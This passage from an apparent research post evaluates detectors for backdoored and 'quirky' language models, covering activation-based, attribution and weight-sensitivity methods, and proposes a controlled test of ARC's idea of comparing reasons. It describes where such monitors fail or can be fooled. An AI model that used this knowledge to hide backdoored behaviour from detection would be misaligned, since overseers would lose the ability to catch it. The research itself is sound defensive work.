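These tests are weaker evidence that the method detects unusual causes than the scores suggest. The abnormal reply was always the same short phrase, while normal replies varied. Since the method measures the loss on the reply, it might be detecting an unusual output, which anyone could have spotted by reading the replies, rather than an unusual cause.

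A test on EleutherAI's quirky addition task avoids that problem, because both Alice and Bob answer only "True" or "False". With only Alice's questions as the trusted set, the version that compares all test inputs with one another separated the two characters perfectly. But the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and activation-based detectors also scored 0.999 or more on EleutherAI's harder version of addition. Repeating the comparison on city populations with Llama, where activation-based detectors failed, would be more informative.

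The theoretical argument for the method is that a hidden mechanism must leave normal behaviour intact, so it should depend on combinations of weights that normal inputs barely use. The researchers checked this on a digit classifier with about 12,500 parameters by measuring how sensitive the loss was to changes along many independent directions in weight space. The 208 directions that mattered most for trusted behaviour covered 90% of the sensitivity for normal images, but covering 90% for backdoored images took 1,605. For detection to work, a combined quantity has to exceed 1. It was 1.15 here, which isn't a large margin.

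This argument applies to a mechanism that someone adds to a working model. It doesn't obviously apply to a system whose good and bad behavior have the same underlying cause, as in Matolcsi's objection to ARC, because the same weights would matter in both cases.

The contents of the trusted set matter, as they do in ARC's rule, which requires bad causes to be rare on D. On one image classifier, the average-correlation score fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when backdoored images made up 5% of the trusted set. Adding images with a different backdoor had almost no effect.

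The method is also slow. It took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2 2B, where the activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds, and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast detector first and using their method on the inputs it flags as suspicious.

### Other recent detectors

Recent work still uses raw activations, both as a method and as a baseline for comparison. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a detector that measures how much a model's internal state changes from each layer to the next and divides each change by its usual standard deviation. The rationale is that abnormal inputs are easiest to detect in dimensions that barely vary on normal inputs.

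That is an argument against explaining only the main sources of variation. A short explanation of the small unit would leave out b, which makes (0, 9, 0) abnormal. ARC's rule uses this omission as a warning sign, but a detector that kept only the main contributions would miss the input.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) compares a detector based on sparse autoencoders with several that model the distribution of activations on safe text, including the Mahalanobis distance. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses attribution graphs more directly, with a classifier that checks a model's reasoning steps using statistics of each step's graph, such as how strongly features fire, which layers they come from and whether the graph is fragmented. A classifier is normally trained on examples of both good and bad steps, which makes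 its task easier than that of a detector trained only on normal behaviour.

### What this shows about comparing reasons

ARC proposed testing an explanation of D on x*, but none of these detectors does that. EleutherAI instead treated contributions as another set of measurements and looked for unusual values. That is a reasonable first experiment, but there is a mathematical reason to expect little from it.

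For a weighted sum, each contribution is a weight times an input's distance from its mean. Rescaling the inputs doesn't change the Mahalanobis distance, so contributions give a different answer from the inputs only if some weights are zero or the gradients change from one input to another. For example, on (0, 9, 0), b is 40 standard deviations above its mean, and its contribution to z is also 40 standard deviations above its own mean. In a real network the gradients do change, but attribution patching at the level of attention heads also loses information, because it reduces each head's whole output to one number.

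The explanations were also incomplete. EleutherAI swapped activations between Alice and Bob prompts and found that, on several tasks, a connection between the last two neuron layers played a large part in switching between the two behaviours. Patching attention heads could not have revealed this connection. Finding it required known examples of Bob's behaviour, which a detector for unknown problems wouldn't have.

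The tasks are a second possible explanation. A quirky model has to represent which character is asking, so a detector can separate Alice from Bob without learning anything about how the model answers. On modular addition, Mistral barely learned to answer differently for Bob, but the activation detector still scored 0.999. By ARC's standard, most of those alarms would be false, because the model was answering both characters in much the same way.

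Novelty unrelated to Bob can also hide the signal. In the science task, more than 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true" and more than 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false", and several detectors scored below 0.5 on it. Similarly, in experiments by Keenan and colleagues, untampered photographs of house numbers formed their own group in a classifier trained on other images.

It is also possible that the idea of comparing reasons is flawed, and that even a good explanation would flag harmless novelty as readily as misbehaviour. The quirky-model results are little evidence for this, because the explanations were poor. The results with changed weights don't rule it out, because backdoors differ much more from normal behaviour than the cases ARC worries about do.

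### A test that would separate the three possibilities

Researchers could start with a small network whose mechanisms they built and therefore know. The network would use a normal rule on most inputs and a faulty one only when two ordinary conditions occur together, such as a certain name and a certain topic. The trusted data would include each condition separately. The researchers would select normal and abnormal test inputs with similar Mahalanobis distances at every layer, so that distance alone wouldn't be enough to tell them apart. They would also add inputs that trigger a new but harmless third mechanism.

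They would run three detectors on these inputs: one that reads activations, one that uses estimated contributions, and one that applies ARC's rule to the mechanisms they built in. If the detector with the true mechanisms caught the faulty rule and the one with estimated contributions didn't, the explanations would be at fault. If both caught it and the activation detector didn't, the earlier tasks were too easy to show the value of contributions. If even the detector with the true mechanisms raised as many alarms on the harmless inputs as on the faulty ones, the idea itself would be at fault, at least for that rule.

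A version that takes less work could use the existing quirky models. Researchers would train one model in which Bob-like names sometimes get accurate answers, and include those questions in the trusted set. A detector that relied on the name would then do no better than chance, so any success beyond that would have to come from how the model reached its answer.
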